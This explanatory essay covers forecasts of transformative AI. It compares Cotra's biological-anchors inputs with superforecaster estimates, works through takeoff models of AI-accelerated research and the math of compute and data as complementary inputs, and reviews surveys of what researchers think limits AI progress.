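Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) describes the report's two parts. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors. She then estimated when that much compute would become affordable, based on hardware prices, developers' willingness to spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

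Data enters this calculation only as a compute cost. For the anchors based on neural networks, Cotra derived the number of learning episodes from the size of the model. She multiplied it by the length of an episode, which is how long the system has to act before it learns how well it did. In simplified form,

training compute = compute per second × seconds per episode × number of episodes.

Suppose a system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has 10¹³ parameters and needs one episode per parameter. These round numbers are illustrative, not Cotra's, and they exclude the extra computation for the backward pass.

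| Length of an episode | Training compute | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10²⁸ FLOP | 320,000 years |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1.1 billion years |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 820 billion years |

Longer episodes delay the forecast date because they require more compute. The formula doesn't account for where a billion years of hour-long tasks would come from, or who would score them. Omitting this is reasonable for Go, but much less so for a month of scientific or managerial work.

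A forecaster who looks only at the cost of a training run would also miss a shortage of text. Under the DeepMind rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 1,800 trillion tokens, six times the estimated stock of usable text.

### What the tournament's forecasters expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each.

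| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that a dollar buys | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

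Some of these differences arise because Cotra and the tournament forecast different quantities. Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get on chips, while the tournament asked about retail prices. The tournament's question on algorithms covered only image classification on ImageNet, where Cotra expected faster gains than in AI generally.

Multiplying the first and third rows of the table gives the largest affordable training run, which is 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra and 2.5 × 10²⁵ for the superforecasters, a 150-fold difference. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about an eighth of Cotra's figure and 20 times the superforecasters', although theirs was for a year earlier. The gap between the forecasts widens with time, because at the table's rates affordable compute would grow 256-fold in ten years with Cotra's inputs but only about 12-fold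 with the superforecasters'.

When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Growth in spending accounted for more of this change than any other input they compared.

The tournament tested Cotra's view of how much computing power developers could afford, but none of its questions covered how much they would need for training, and her model is very sensitive to that number. The superforecasters probably did not accept the rest of the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. Part of that difference may come from the definition in the direct question, which required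 the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

Concerns about data led some forecasters to expect less spending. In a companion post, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote one team's argument that language models were already short of data. The team thought there would not be enough text to optimally train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so developers would use smaller models and less compute in the near term. Another team wrote that text-based systems might be "hitting a wall".

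These teams drew a sensible conclusion from the Chinchilla result, published a few months earlier, but they treated the supply of text as nearly fixed. Three years later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 26 times as many as were used for Chinchilla. Forecasters who include data as an input also have to forecast how much more of it developers will find.

The companion post applies the tournament's forecasts to another model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach of May 2023. Epoch AI estimated the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology, but still expressed it as an amount of compute. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs.

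### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra estimated when developers could afford the training. Tom Davidson's 2023 model covers takeoff, the period when AI systems speed up their own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of takeoff, built on a "compute-centric framework". Like earlier forecasts, it therefore measures progress towards advanced AI mainly in compute.

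Cunningham and colleagues' own paper, published in September 2026, is also about this feedback. More capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. The process accelerates without further growth in compute or staff if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1.

The three factors are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues fill in the formula as follows:

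1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they set the return to research at 1.
2. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their estimate for the effect of algorithms is 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.
3. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

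They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is below the threshold, though they think the effect has been growing. They call the estimate rough because companies publish almost nothing about several of its inputs.

The calculation has no term for data, but Cunningham and colleagues include data in a fuller version of the model, as an input to AI's abilities alongside compute and algorithms. They warn that a lack of high-quality data could hold those abilities back. As a counterpoint, they cite the view that better methods mostly make data more productive, though Ho considers his own evidence for this weak.

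A shortage of data could change the result considerably, because the figure of 6.5 comes from years when datasets were growing quickly. If a shortage halved that figure, each point on the index would have to make research about 31% more productive, twice the original threshold.

A shortage of data could also affect some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while other economically useful abilities lag for lack of data. AI research could then speed up without a similar change in the rest of the economy.

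In their model, companies can also overcome the shortage as AI becomes more capable, because it earns them more money to spend on data as well as chips, and a growing economy generates more data. This would help less with data that takes years to collect.

### Complementary inputs

Two inputs are complementary if more of one is worth little without more of the other. A delivery company with ten vans and one driver gains almost nothing from an eleventh van. For compute C and data D, a simple formula with this property is

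output = 2/(1/C + 1/D).

If compute and data both start at 1, output is 1. With ten times the compute and the same data, output is 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. With a hundred times the compute it is 1.98, and no amount of compute can raise it above 2.

Cunningham and colleagues apply a similar formula to a different case, a system that needs two algorithms and whose total compute is the sum of what each one needs. If AI improves only one of them, progress is fast at first and then stalls, because the other accounts for nearly all the compute still needed.

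Other assumptions give very different forecasts. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output could be their average, (C + D)/2. An intermediate assumption is that output is the square root of their product, √(C × D).

| Compute | Data | Perfect substitutes | Intermediate | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
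| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three are cases of one formula,

output = ((Cʳ + Dʳ)/2)^(1/r),

where r is 1 for perfect substitutes, close to 0 for the intermediate case and −1 for the complements in the table. The lower r is, the more a shortage of one input limits the gains from the other.

The first and last rows show that all three formulas give the same output when compute and data grow at the same rate. The historical record is therefore little help in choosing between them. A forecaster could fit any of the formulas to such a history and then forecast 1.98 or 50.5, depending on the formula, for a future in which only compute grows.

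The DeepMind formula for loss resembles the complementary case, because enlarging the model cannot remove the loss caused by too little text. But repeated passes over the same data and ensembles let compute replace some data, and self-play in Go replaced all the human data, which implies a higher r. A single value of r for all of AI would be misleading, so forecasters would do better to estimate r separately for each kind of work.

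### How to measure the dependence

The most direct test of whether compute and data are complements or substitutes would hold data fixed, increase compute and measure how well the resulting systems do particular jobs. The increase has to be large, because doubling compute alone raises output by 33% if the inputs are complements, 41% in the intermediate case and 50% if they are substitutes, and these are hard to tell apart in practice. A tenfold increase gives 1.8, 3.2 or 5.5 times the output. Researchers have run such experiments with small language models, but they mostly measured loss rather than performance on particular jobs.

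Spending offers another test. If a company chooses the cheapest combination of inputs under the complementary formula, then

spending on data / spending on compute = √(price of data / price of compute).

When compute becomes four times cheaper and the price of data stays the same, spending on data should double relative to spending on compute. In the intermediate case, this ratio would not change. If the inputs are close substitutes, it would fall, because the company would buy compute instead of data.

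This test needs figures on what AI companies spend on data, but Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates and ask the companies to publish their spending. They suggest that outsiders could build partial estimates from suppliers of training data, such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Even good figures on past spending would be weak evidence of how much developers depended on free web text.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The same questions would work for data. The survey would cost little, but the answers would have to be accurate enough to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 41%. An earlier attempt used changes in the relative prices of compute and research staff to measure how far compute can replace staff, but the results were inconclusive.

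### What limits researchers' own projects

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier surveys of AI researchers about these inputs. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in 2016, experts ranked certain algorithmic approaches as the most likely contributors to high-level machine intelligence, followed by computing power and then data. In a survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, published in 2019, a majority of experts predicted that unlimited computing power would speed up progress by at least 50%. That survey included no comparable question about data, so its results cannot show whether the experts thought computing power or data was scarcer.

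In 2022, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed American researchers about their own work. They had email addresses for about 31,000 people, most of whom had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

Most respondents said people were the scarcest resource. For the project they considered their most significant, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Just over half (52%) said they would hire people first if their current project's budget doubled, while about a fifth would buy compute and a similar share would collect or clean data.

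The survey asked how often in the past two years respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because of a shortage of data or compute. Respondents reported all three more often for data than for compute. Still, 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" for lack of compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

The same researchers gave a different answer about the field as a whole. The survey asked whether each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade and would drive it over the next:

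| Factor | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents ranked compute as the most important input to AI progress over the past decade, but few would have spent extra money on it first. These answers are compatible because a few companies train the most capable systems, while a typical researcher studies a narrower problem that takes far less compute. A hospital researcher, for example, may be short of labelled scans even though the web has plenty of text for training chatbots.

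Researchers also choose projects that fit their resources. One respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute would not block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. Counting abandoned projects understates how much the lack of compute shapes research, because a researcher who never considers training a large language model will not report having abandoned one.

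Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough in future and were more likely to see compute as a driver of progress. Their work is probably closest to that of the leading companies. Gelles and colleagues surveyed too few of these respondents to draw firm conclusions, and they collected the answers before ChatGPT appeared and spending on AI rose sharply.

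### What researchers think drove progress

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers to imagine a different past. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences responded, 17% of those contacted. Each received a random selection of the questions. Five of these asked how much less progress AI would have made if one input had grown more slowly or been scarcer:

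| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| The cost of computing hardware fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort went into larger and more available training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

The hardware question roughly halves the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, from 20-fold (a little over four halvings) to 5-fold (a little over two). The data question concerns effort rather than the amount of data, and it also lets respondents imagine lower-quality datasets. The difference between 60% and 50% is therefore weak evidence that hardware mattered more.

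Respondents' median estimates of how much progress would be lost by halving the growth of hardware, datasets or algorithms alone add up to 160%. If progress were the sum of separate contributions from each input, these losses could add up to no more than 50%, because halving every contribution would halve progress. If the inputs were strict complements, so that the slowest-growing one determined the rate of progress, halving the growth of any one would lose 50%, which is close to what respondents said. Read literally, the answers suggest that researchers think each input is nearly useless without the others.

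However, they may not have meant that. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) noticed that suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, and suspected that some had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% would mean that halving one input would have stopped all progress for ten years.

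The top of the ranking was similar in 2023. Respondents expected the largest loss of progress from a slower fall in the cost of computing, and the smallest from less researcher effort or slower algorithmic progress. Their views on every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues concluded that the fairly even results contradict the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. The results at least show that many researchers now attribute a large share of progress to data, which the forecasts of the 1990s did not.

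These answers are opinions about a past that nobody observed, and wording can change survey answers a great deal. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

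AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 10% responded. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098.

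According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts samples from. These researchers are the most likely to know whether a shortage of chips or good data is holding back the largest training runs.
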